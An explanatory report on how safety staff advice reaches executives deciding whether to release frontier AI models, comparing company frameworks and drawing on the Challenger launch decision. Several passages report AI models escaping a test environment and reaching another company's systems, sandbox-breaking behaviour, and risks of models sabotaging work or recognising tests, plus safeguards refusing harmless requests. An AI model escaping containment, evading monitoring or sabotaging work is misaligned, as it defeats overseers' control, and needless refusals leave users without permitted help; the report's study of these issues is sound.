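# How safety staff advice reaches executives who decide on releasing frontier AI systems

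## Who advises, who decides and what a release decision involves

A frontier AI system is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its time. It learns patterns from very large amounts of data and can do many kinds of tasks, from writing software to answering biology questions. A small number of companies build these systems, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in the United States and several developers in China. The abilities that make a system useful often make it dangerous too. For example, a model that can find flaws in hospital software for the people who repair them can also find them for an extortionist.

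The companies therefore employ safety staff to assess or reduce the harm a system could do. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that OpenAI was advertising for a head of preparedness to develop threat models (accounts of how a model could lead to serious harm), run capability evaluations (tests of what a model can do) and set risk thresholds. Other safety staff include alignment researchers, who study whether a model acts as its developers intended, and security specialists, who guard it against theft and keep it contained during tests. Safety staff advise the executives who decide whether to release a system. Few of these executives have run the tests themselves, so they depend on what safety staff tell them.

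### What executives choose between

The go/no-go decision is the final choice to release, delay, restrict or withhold a model. In 2026, companies often chose options between full release and withholding.

A company can delay a release or restrict who gets access to the model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model the company held back when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Google first gave Gemini 4 Argon only to vetted cybersecurity experts and set no date for general availability, according to BOL News' *Google restricts new Gemini AI model over misuse risks*. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general sale and gave it to a small number of partners for defensive security work. Later, in September 2026, Anthropic released a single trained model as two products: Fable 5.1 for everybody, with safeguards that block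 high-risk requests, and Mythos 5.1 for vetted users, with some of those safeguards relaxed.

Whether a release can be reversed matters to the decision. A company can quickly withdraw access to a model it runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall one it has published for download.

The remaining option is internal deployment, in which only the company's own staff or systems use the model. The most advanced systems often enter service this way first, so this option can be less cautious than it sounds. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that outsiders know far less about how companies make these decisions than about how they release models publicly.

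### A typical release

Work on a release begins during training. Developers first train the model on a huge body of text and other data, then train it further to behave as a useful assistant, saving snapshots along the way. Evaluators test several snapshots. Some tests use a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, because if a model refuses to answer a question about viruses, for example, evaluators learn little about its knowledge of them.

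Anthropic evaluated Mythos 5.1 using automated tests, red teaming and uplift trials. In red teaming, experts try to get dangerous help out of the model. Uplift trials measure how much the model adds to what people can do. In one exercise, five biologists with doctorates worked with specialists in language models for 16 hours to see whether such teams could match the world's leading experts. Outside organisations also tested the model.

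Safety staff compare the results with capability thresholds, which are preset levels of dangerous ability that trigger extra safeguards or review. One threshold in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the ability to give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the evaluation organisation METR, compares the safety policies of twelve companies. Nine of the companies set capability thresholds, nine set conditions for halting a deployment, and eight set conditions for halting development.

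Engineers then build and test safeguards, such as classifiers (smaller programs that detect and block dangerous requests), limits on who may use the model, and monitoring. The danger that remains is called the residual risk, and someone must decide whether to accept it.

Internal deployment usually starts before public release and has become a separate checkpoint. OpenAI now divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before each new stage. Before wide internal use of Mythos Preview in February 2026, Anthropic held a 24-hour review, its first of this kind, to check that the model would not damage the company's own systems. Internal use also reveals problems that tests miss. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes such a case, in which OpenAI gave some staff a model built for long tasks, saw new kinds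 of failure and paused access.

OpenAI's staff prepare a Capabilities Report, on whether the model has crossed a threshold, and a Safeguards Report, on how well the protections work. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, an internal committee called the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) reviews both, assesses the residual risk and recommends to the leadership whether the model is safe enough to deploy. Some developers want to go further and write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use, as is done in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls safety cases an "aspirational north star", and they are still far off. Ziosi and colleagues warn that a safety case cannot rule out risks that nobody has thought of, so it may create false confidence.

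Executives then decide whether to release the model. If they do, the company usually publishes a system card with it, a technical report on how the company developed, tested and safeguarded the model. These reports can be very long. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, counted 14 pages in Google's model card and 217 in the accompanying safety report. Even at that length, such a document presents the company's conclusion and evidence but does not record the debate that preceded the conclusion.

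### Judging a risk and accepting it

"Is it safe to release?" combines two questions. Experts should judge how likely a harm is and how bad it would be, but whether the risk is worth taking is a value judgement that can't be settled by test results.

Risk managers in other industries separate estimating a risk from deciding whether to accept it. In the standard process, as Ziosi and colleagues describe it, analysts estimate likelihood and consequences, and the estimate is then compared with criteria for acceptable risk in a separate step. OpenAI's written process follows the same order. The company estimates the probability and severity of harm for several kinds of catastrophe, including incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, and then considers whether to accept the residual risk.

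Suppose a biosecurity specialist and a chief executive agree that a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of contributing to such an incident within a year. They can still disagree about releasing it without either making a scientific mistake. The specialist has no special standing to decide how much danger the public should bear in exchange for faster drug research, and it isn't obvious that the chief executive does either. In the military, elected leaders have the final say even against expert advice, a principle called civilian primacy, but a chief executive isn't elected. Ziosi and colleagues note that the US Federal Aviation Administration, not individual companies, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents.

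In practice, assessing a model's risk and deciding whether to accept it are not fully separate. When tests cannot settle whether a model has crossed a threshold, someone has to choose a default. OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out, which places the burden of proof on whoever believes the model is safe. This choice appears in a technical report, but it reflects a view about whether overestimating or underestimating risk is the worse mistake. An executive who is willing to take a risk may also find it easier to call the evidence weak than to admit that willingness.

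Weak evidence leaves more room for both moves, and the evidence is getting weaker in one respect. Models now score so high on many tests that the tests no longer distinguish between them. Anthropic acknowledged in the system card for Mythos Preview that its conclusions about capability "increasingly rely on subjective judgments". Outsiders sometimes reject those judgements outright. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), for example, rejects Anthropic's account of whether its newest model could dramatically speed up research.

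### Advising, blocking and deciding for someone else

What safety staff can do about a bad decision depends on the kind of authority they hold. Staff with advisory authority have the right to be consulted and to make recommendations, but they can't block a decision. The SAG has advisory authority, because OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lets the company's leadership approve or reject the group's recommendations.

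Someone with a veto can block a release that others want but cannot order one. OpenAI's nonprofit parent has a Safety and Security Committee that can halt releases. The advocacy group Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes court testimony from the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, that the committee had formally requested a delay twice.

A superior who delegates authority lets someone else make a defined class of decisions without asking each time, until the superior takes the power back. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) has something like this authority on one question. After the company's specialists have documented their findings, the RSO makes the "ultimate determination" of how a new model affects Anthropic's published risk assessment.

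Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urged OpenAI to remove its leadership's ability to override the SAG, which would give the group something close to a veto. It also called on Google DeepMind to establish clear decision-making authority. Formal power is a poor guide to influence, though, because an adviser whose recommendations executives nearly always follow may shape more releases than a committee that rarely uses its veto.

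### Where advice can fail

Someone must form safety advice, voice it and pass it up, and an executive must then understand it, weigh it and answer it. The process can fail at any of these steps.

Safety staff may misjudge a model in the first place. Anthropic admitted that, late in its testing of Mythos Preview, it found oversights that had put it at risk of underestimating the model. An evaluator may also keep quiet about a worry because they can't quantify it. A worry that does reach a manager may be understated in the summary. When chemistry experts probed Mythos 5.1 for Anthropic, two rated its help as comparable to that of a knowledgeable expert and another gave it a score of zero. A one-line summary that averaged those ratings would not reflect any of those experts' opinions.

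An executive can also misread an accurate sentence. "We cannot rule out that the model has this ability" is easy to hear as "we found no sign of it", but the two call for different decisions. Even an executive who understands the warning has to weigh it against everything else they are dealing with. Somebody should reply to safety staff afterwards. Otherwise they cannot tell whether the executive rejected their advice or never saw it, and the lack of a reply may affect whether they speak up next time.

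Small losses add up along such a chain. If each of the six steps worked nine times in ten, independently of the others, only about 53% of warnings would get through all six (0.9 to the sixth power). The figures are invented, and real steps are not independent, but the example illustrates how a company with conscientious staff can still lose a warning. Early failures are also the hardest for executives to see, because they cannot tell a concern that nobody raised from no concern at all.

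If an executive understands a warning, weighs it and declines it with reasons, the process for passing on advice has not failed. The executive disagrees with the advice, and may be right.

### Two ways to be wrong

A company can err by releasing a dangerous model or by withholding a safe one. Any rule that makes one error rarer tends to make the other more common, unless the company also gets better at telling dangerous models from safe ones.

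Much of the harm from a dangerous release falls on people and organizations outside the company, such as a hospital whose records a criminal steals with the model's help or, in the worst cases, a large part of the public. The company is also harmed, through lawsuits, lost customers and new regulation. Outsiders can be harmed even without a release. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models had escaped a test environment during a security evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others.

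Withholding a safe model hurts the company first, through lost sales, but it also hurts users. Google said Argon had found a critical flaw, missed by earlier frontier models, in software used by hospitals worldwide. A company can also release a model but restrict it too much. Anthropic tuned Fable 5's safeguards conservatively to release the model "both safely and quickly", in the words of its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), and accepted that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. By November, Fable 5.2 was blocking about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, with safeguards that the company called equally robust, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). If that is right, many of the earlier refusals did not make anyone safer.

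A little algebra shows why it matters who does the counting. Let p be the probability that a model is dangerous, H the harm from releasing it if it is, and B the benefit lost by withholding it if it is not. Releasing has an expected cost of p × H, and withholding an expected cost of (1 − p) × B. Release is the cheaper choice only when

p < B / (B + H).

If B is 1 unit and H is 99, the company should release only when p is below 1%. If an executive counts only the 9 units of harm that would fall on the company and ignores the 90 that would fall on others, the limit rises to 10%, even though the evidence is the same. Counting only the company's share can also make the executive too cautious, because the company receives only part of the benefit. Safety staff can help to estimate p and H, but whose losses to count is again a question about values.

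Executives do this weighing under pressure from several sides. Competitors may not wait. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI says pausing training of its most capable models put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it made such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories held to comparable standards. Revenue from one model helps to pay for the next, and investors expect growth. Launch schedules add to the pressure. According to People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace*, David Robinson, who helped draft OpenAI's safety framework and has since left, wrote that the company "sprints from one launch to the next", and OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*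 reports that California has sued OpenAI, alleging a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. Governments can also intervene abruptly. On June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5, a US export control directive effectively suspended access to it worldwide. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* reports that the order was issued without a systematic evaluation, after another company found a way around the model's safeguards and alerted officials who had taken no part in the earlier safety tests.

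## The formal route from safety staff to the final decision

Most leading AI companies have published rules for handling their models' most dangerous abilities, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Companies began writing these rules voluntarily, but California and the European Union now have legal requirements that overlap with them. If a specialist thinks a model is too dangerous to release, the rules determine who reads the evidence, who decides, and whether anyone can overturn the decision.

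### OpenAI

The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research. The framework is meant to prevent "severe harm", defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Staff run automated tests on every model the framework covers and send the results to the SAG in the Capabilities Report. The SAG then decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. If it needs more evidence to decide, it can ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or tests by outside experts. For a model that has crossed a threshold, the SAG also reads the Safeguards Report, in which staff describe how the harm could happen, the protections against each possibility, how well these work and what risk remains. It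 can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose changes. OpenAI wants those proposals to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

Under Appendix B of the framework, "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, makes every final decision, including whether to accept the residual risk. Leadership also appoints the SAG's members, for one-year terms, and its chair, who makes final decisions within the group. Leadership can decide without the SAG, and the group cannot "filibuster", so it can't delay a release by withholding its recommendation. The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand reports and review Leadership's decisions, and the board can reverse those decisions.

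The chief executive appoints SAG members, decides whether to renew their terms, and hears their objections to a release. This doesn't prove that members hold back, and a chief executive who wants good advice has reason to appoint people who will give it. But the rules don't protect members if the chief executive doesn't want good advice.

The SAG has more power earlier in the process. It approves the threat models, which determine which kinds of harm to test for. It also makes the final decision when it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, and a model that isn't covered never reaches the formal review.

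An override also leaves a record inside the company. OpenAI promises to document the SAG's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, with limits for very sensitive information. OpenAI also promises to publish its reasoning for a major deployment, but its list of things to disclose doesn't include the SAG's recommendation.

On 28 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) added a Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how it complies with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The Preparedness Framework remains the foundation, and the new document refers to that framework's Appendix B for who decides. The new document sets a much lower threshold for serious harm than the Preparedness Framework does. It also makes the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited, which provides the models in the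 EU, responsible for overseeing these risks for EU purposes.

The newer framework requires OpenAI, when it accepts a risk, to write down why, including the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would stop holding. This could matter a good deal to safety staff. Suppose the company accepts a cyber risk because its monitoring catches most attacks. If an engineer later finds that it doesn't, they can point to a condition the company itself set, which is easier than reopening the whole decision.

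After the Hugging Face incident in July 2026, OpenAI changed the process again and introduced staged safety reviews. It described the SAG's role in them loosely, writing in November that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the group and overseen by the board committee. Under Appendix B, by contrast, the SAG is responsible for assessing each deployment in scope. The difference could be careless wording, or some decisions to move a model forward may no longer pass through the SAG.

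Safety cases would move the written argument even earlier. In September OpenAI proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) could continue. Staff would have to justify further training even when no launch was under discussion. The company was still working on a framework to codify the practice.

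Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was planning further changes because it considered its Preparedness Framework, most of which dates from 2023, a poor fit for the systems it now builds. The escape had exposed a gap between the rules and practice, since OpenAI had not been running its monitoring on the model that got out. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, attributed this to the company underestimating what the model could do. A committee that reviews evidence can do little about an unmonitored model because it has little evidence to review.

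#### The dispute over the Preparedness team

OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July and given its work to senior staff in existing teams, with separate people responsible for biological and cyber risks. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the company described the change as streamlining ahead of a stock market listing.

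OpenAI then denied the report. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told Constantin, adding that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) carried the same statement. The *Financial Times* did not withdraw its story.

The two accounts differ less than the headlines suggest. Both say that separate leaders handle separate subjects, but they disagree about whether these people still form a team. Constantin's original article made the more serious criticism that no single team now has a complete overview. If OpenAI's description is right, Jain has that overview, or is at least in a position to get it.

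Somebody needs to consider the risks together, because they can combine. The Preparedness Framework gives the example of a model that is good at hacking and can also work alone for long periods. Such a model might get around OpenAI's monitoring and so undermine the company's ability to track every other risk. A cyber specialist and an autonomy specialist could each file an accurate report without either noticing the combined danger.

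### Anthropic

At Anthropic, the main document is the Risk Report. Under the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4 of which took effect on 8 July, these reports describe what its models can do, how they might cause a catastrophe and what protections are in place. They must also give the company's reasoning on whether the benefits of training or deploying the models justify the risks. Anthropic publishes the reports with some redactions.

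Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is structured much like a safety case. Anthropic sets out eight numbered claims to argue that its models are unlikely to sabotage the company's work. The first is that the models probably lack strong covert abilities. The report then lists ways the argument could fail, for example if models recognise tests more often than the company thinks. It also describes the review before internal deployment and includes a review by Claude, Anthropic's own model, of the risk assessment. The numbered claims make it easier for a dissenting employee to say which one is wrong instead of objecting to the conclusion in general.

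The chief executive and the RSO approve the reports and the release decisions that follow from them. Under the version of the policy in force until February 2026, these two executives received internal feedback along with the specialists' findings. Before deploying a model, they had to share their decision, the findings and the feedback with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of Anthropic's directors. Anthropic says the governance commitments in the current version are similar to the earlier ones.

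In April 2026, Anthropic authorised the Trust to request external reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the choice of reviewers, and promised it regular briefings (Anthropic, 2026). These changes do not let the Trust veto a release, but they make it harder for executives to choose a friendly reviewer or keep a problem from the Trust.

Anthropic requires both the chief executive and the RSO to approve a release, while OpenAI requires only one person's approval. The RSO can therefore stop a release that the chief executive wants, but the second approval adds little if the RSO always defers to the chief executive.

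### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels" and, below them, alert thresholds that give early warning. In the February 2025 version, a model that reached an alert threshold required a response plan, and the company named three bodies that might approve it: Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. If a model had reached a critical level, general release had to wait until the appropriate body found the safety case adequate. As written, this rule gives a committee the power to hold back a release, which OpenAI's SAG lacks. But the three bodies were only examples, so staff could not tell from the list which council would rule on a particular model.

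Under its Frontier AI Framework, also from February 2025, Meta would not release a model at "high" risk and would stop developing one at "critical" risk. Staff assessed the residual risk, and a multidisciplinary group reviewed the assessment where needed. A leadership team could then ask for more testing, require further safeguards or approve the release.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, chose numbers. Its Risk Management Framework of August 2025 set a limit of fewer than 1 in 20 answers to restricted questions, such as those about making biological weapons. For honesty, it required a model to lie in fewer than half of the cases on MASK, a test of whether models stick to what they believe under pressure. The company planned to assign "risk owners" to deal with particular risks. Anyone can check a number like 1 in 20, which makes it harder to argue away. It is only as good as the test behind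 it, though, and a model that lies 49% of the time would pass.

| Company and rules | Main evidence | Final decision | Others with a role |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2025, 2026) | Capabilities Report and Safeguards Report | Chief executive or a delegate | SAG recommends; board can reverse |
| Anthropic (2026) | Risk Report | Chief executive and RSO | Trust can request an external review and approves the reviewers |
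| Google DeepMind (February 2025) | Alert-threshold tests, response plan, safety case | A company council | AGI Safety Council reviews how the company applies the framework |
| Meta (February 2025) | Assessment of residual risk | A leadership team | Multidisciplinary reviewers |
| xAI (August 2025) | Test results against numerical limits | No named decision-maker | Risk owners for particular risks |

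### How a threshold works, and how judgement weakens it

When a company sets a capability threshold, it commits to a response before it knows the test results. Once staff establish that a model has the dangerous ability, that response should follow without staff having to argue about revenue or competitors.

OpenAI's framework has two such levels. A model with "High" capability significantly increases existing risks and needs adequate safeguards before release. A model with "Critical" capability creates a new kind of danger, which the company must protect against even during development. For each Critical ability, OpenAI committed to halt further development until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

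Yet someone still has to judge whether the model has crossed the line. OpenAI's automated tests have "indicative thresholds", scores that suggest a model may have the ability, but the determination reflects "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". A specialist who reports a high score may then have to defend the test itself. At that point the specialist is advising again, and an executive who dislikes the finding can dispute it by questioning the test.

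Companies have decent reasons for keeping this discretion. Tests can be badly designed, and a company that stopped work at every false alarm would soon stop trusting its tests. Judgement can also make a company more careful. For example, when in doubt, OpenAI assumes that a model has crossed a threshold. It also treats a test result as a minimum for what a model can do, since users often find better ways to draw out its abilities.

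OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyber capabilities affected work on Astra, a model the company developed in 2026, before the evidence was conclusive. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in August, after early tests, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, and it paused the Astra work that did not meet stricter security requirements. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the designation, its first at that level, in *Path to Astra*.

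In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, but the model reached that level while the company was still revising it. Whether a partial pause was enough depended on when the Critical safeguards counted as specified, which OpenAI itself decided.

The SAG again has discretion when it assesses whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, because no number defines "sufficiently". It also considers the risk that other companies' models already pose. If a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. To do so, it has to confirm the situation rigorously, judge that the change won't meaningfully increase overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly and stay more protective than the competitor. These conditions are fairly demanding, but OpenAI itself decides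 whether it has met them.

Anthropic has tried to define at least one of its thresholds precisely. It will count AI research as automated if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. A doubling in the pace of AI progress would also count, if automation plausibly explains much of it. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally improve threefold in a year, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9 times. Doubling the pace would fit two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9 = 81 times.

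The arithmetic is clear but hard to apply, because staff must estimate how fast progress would have been without AI's help and then decide how much of the difference automation explains. In February 2026, while an earlier version of this threshold was in force, Anthropic said that ruling out that a model had crossed it required assessments "more subjective than we would like". The company therefore chose to write a report on the risk of sabotage for every new model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model had crossed the threshold. This seems a sensible way to handle a vague threshold, because safety staff can do the work without first having to convince others that it is necessary.

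A company can also change the rules. Anthropic put nine versions of its policy into effect between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. Many of the edits were minor and some added oversight, but others reduced what the company had to do. In May 2025, for instance, it narrowed a security standard, which no longer had to cover sophisticated insiders. Regular revision makes sense in a fast-moving field, but safety staff can rely less on a commitment that executives can revise at short notice.

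### Anthropic's removal of its pause commitment

The largest change came on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic replaced its policy with version 3.0. Until then, it had committed to reducing the risk from its models to an acceptable level, or stopping if it could not, whatever other developers did.

The new policy separates the measures Anthropic plans to take regardless of what others do from those it thinks the whole industry should take. The company says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally" about the industry-wide measures, and promises to follow them only where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing so too. It also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it will grade itself against but does not treat as hard commitments.

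Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem, in which each party acting alone does worse than if all acted together. The danger to society depends on what every developer does. If a careful company pauses and the others don't, the companies with the weakest protections set the pace of development, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. The pause could then leave the world less safe. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

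The argument has some force. A promise to stop isn't worth much if the company would break it under pressure, and it may be better to admit that in advance. But the argument depends on the assumptions that competitors would carry on and that Anthropic's presence at the frontier makes the field safer. The second is hard for Anthropic to judge impartially, since its business depends on the answer.

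Judging each release by its marginal risk, the extra risk that one company's model adds to what already exists, can also let total risk keep rising while every company follows its own rule. As a hypothetical example, suppose existing models carry a 2% annual chance of a catastrophe, and each of five companies is about to release a model that adds 0.1 percentage points. A company that refused to release into a world with more than 1% total risk would stop, but one that asked only whether its own model added more than 0.2 points would go ahead. All five could pass that second test, and together they would raise the risk to 2.5%.

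Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* includes Nathan Calvin's list of reasons to doubt Anthropic, one of which is the new policy. Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, objected that the policy gives up unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when the company can't provide enough assurance about risk. He also criticised a separate compliance framework as weaker and said it had no binding provisions on internal deployment. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied with a list of sacrifices the company had made for safety, including delaying Mythos and filtering biological information aggressively.

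Amodei's examples suggest that Anthropic will sometimes accept a loss when no rule requires it to. The company has also said that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate. But Calvin's complaint was about commitments, and a chief executive who voluntarily delays one model is not committed to delaying the next.

The change alters what safety staff have to prove. Under the old policy, a specialist who showed that a model was dangerous and that the safeguards fell short could point to a rule that required the company to act. Under the new one, the specialist may also need to persuade the chief executive and the RSO that the danger outweighs the benefits, and perhaps that a pause would achieve anything while competitors continue. Much of this additional argument concerns markets and politics, in which the executives have far more expertise than a biologist or security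 engineer.

Anthropic's safety framework is still in use. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2026 that Anthropic had activated part of it shortly before its planned stock market listing, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). That article is a short, AI-written summary, so it is weak evidence for what the company did as a result.

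### Outside ratings

Several organisations grade the companies' rules. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, uses the standards of established risk management to score how well each company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how well it governs the whole process. In July 2025 it gave Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. The low scores across all five companies matter more than their ranking.

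The Future of Life Institute has a panel of independent experts assign letter grades to companies. For its December 2025 index, the panel judged eight companies on 35 indicators in six areas, including governance and accountability. Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+ overall, Google DeepMind a C, and xAI and Meta a D. A company could earn its overall grade through good research or openness without clearly defining who has the right to make which decisions.

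Both ratings also predate the changes of 2026, including Anthropic's new policy and OpenAI's staged reviews. Both rely heavily on company disclosures, so graders can detect a missing rule more easily than one a company ignores. For example, they can see that OpenAI's leadership is allowed to overrule the SAG, but outsiders have much more trouble finding out how often it has done so.

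## How warnings lose force on the way up: the two space shuttle losses

Outsiders can rarely trace a warning inside an AI company from the person who raised it to the person who made the decision. They can do so for the losses of two US space shuttles, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, because investigators published testimony and documents from inside NASA. Each accident killed seven astronauts, and in both cases engineers had worried about the part of the shuttle that later failed.

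### The evening before Challenger

Two solid-fuel boosters helped lift the shuttle off the pad. The contractor Morton Thiokol built them in segments, with a pair of rubber O-rings at each joint to keep hot gas from escaping. After several flights, engineers found that gas had eroded the first ring or blown past it, leaving soot behind.

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) reconstructed the evening of 27 January 1986 almost hour by hour. The forecast temperature for the next morning's launch was about 26°F (−3°C). The O-rings had been at 53°F (12°C) on the coldest earlier flight.

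At 5:45 p.m. Thiokol staff phoned NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which supervised the boosters, about the problem. Judson Lovingood, a deputy manager at Marshall, thought they were recommending a delay. His superior, Stanley Reinartz, heard only "some questions and issues" to look into. Reinartz decided not to alert the officials above him.

A larger teleconference began at 8:45. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol seal specialist, explained that rubber hardens in the cold, so sealing the joint would be like pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. The first ring would take longer to seal, and by then the second might no longer be able to take over. The flight at 53°F had left the worst soot so far. Boisjoly said he couldn't quantify his concern when asked to, and somebody pointed out that a flight at 75°F had left soot too. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, then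 gave the company's recommendation not to launch with the O-rings below 53°F.

George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project for NASA, objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a flight, after 24 successful flights without it. By his own account, he may have said that such a rule could delay the launch until April. Joe Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster programme, first supported his engineers, then asked for five minutes off the call.

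The private discussion lasted about half an hour. Arnold Thompson, another engineer, sketched the joint on a pad in front of the managers, and Boisjoly showed them photographs of the soot. Both men gave up when they felt nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, the most senior Thiokol manager in the room, said they had to make a management decision and told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, then agreed to recommend launching. They reasoned that the first ring could survive three times the worst erosion seen so far, and that the second would hold if the first did not.

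At about 11 p.m. Kilminster read out the new recommendation. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. The NASA managers had not heard the engineers' objections in the private discussion, because every site had muted its line.

Managers passed on even less of the warning as it went up. Half an hour later, Mulloy told Arnold Aldrich, the manager of the whole shuttle programme, about bad weather in the area where ships would recover the boosters, but not about the O-rings. He later testified that the matter had been resolved at his level. At about 5 a.m. Marshall's director, William Lucas, heard that Thiokol had raised a concern about the cold and that the discussion had ended in favour of launch. Lucas told the Commission he would have objected if he had known that nearly all of Thiokol's engineers opposed the flight. Aldrich, his superior Jesse Moore and the launch director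 all testified that they had not known about Thiokol's objections.

In less than twelve hours, advice not to launch below 53°F was being described as a concern that had since been resolved, and the officials with the final say were not told even that. After serious O-ring damage in 1985, the booster project had placed a formal constraint on further launches, which Mulloy had then waived for six flights in a row. Neither Aldrich nor Moore knew of the constraint or the waivers, and several inches of readiness paperwork for Challenger did not mention the O-ring problem. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch.

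### From proving safety to proving danger

Thiokol usually had to convince Marshall that its boosters were ready to fly. Lund testified that the roles switched that evening without his noticing, and he found himself looking for proof that the launch would fail. "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work," he said. Boisjoly described the same reversal.

When evidence is inconclusive, the decision can depend entirely on who has to prove their case. Suppose everyone on the call had put the chance of a seal failure at 10%. Nobody could then have proved that the flight was safe or that it would fail. With that same estimate, the shuttle would have stayed on the ground if managers had to prove the flight was safe, and flown if engineers had to prove it would fail.

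Lund tried to meet an impossible standard. He could not have proved that cold joints always fail, because they do not. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, pointed out to Boisjoly at the hearing that five of the joints had held even on the flight that killed the crew.

Still, the engineers could have made a stronger case. NASA officials said that their data "didn't hold together", according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says*, and a comparison between one cold flight with soot and one warm flight with soot does look inconclusive. What the comparison lacked was the flights without damage. Investigators later counted all 24 flights for which they had data. O-rings had suffered damage on all four flights with joints at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest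 flights would all be among the seven damaged ones is

(7 × 6 × 5 × 4) / (24 × 23 × 22 × 21) ≈ 0.003,

or about 1 in 300. This calculation doesn't show that a seal would fail at 26°F, but it would have answered the objection about the 75°F flight. The engineers had only an afternoon to prepare.

Hardy had promised not to overrule the contractor, Thiokol, which gave its managers something close to a veto. They could have stopped the launch by repeating their first recommendation against it.

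### Did managers ignore the engineers?

In *Ethical Decisions*, Boisjoly calls the private discussion an "unethical decision-making forum". The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed their position at Marshall's urging, against their engineers' views, to please a major customer. In this account, the engineers understood the danger and the managers overrode them for commercial reasons.

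The sociologist Diane Vaughan disagreed. Her book *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) places the main error years before the teleconference. She called it the "normalization of deviance", which *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) describes as a gradual process in which people redefine an anomaly as normal. The first O-ring damage was unexpected, since the designers had not intended the rings to erode at all. Engineers and managers studied it, decided there was enough margin and flew again. When the shuttle came back safely, the next case of damage looked less alarming. Vaughan also described "structural secrecy", the way an organisation's layers keep information from the people who need it.

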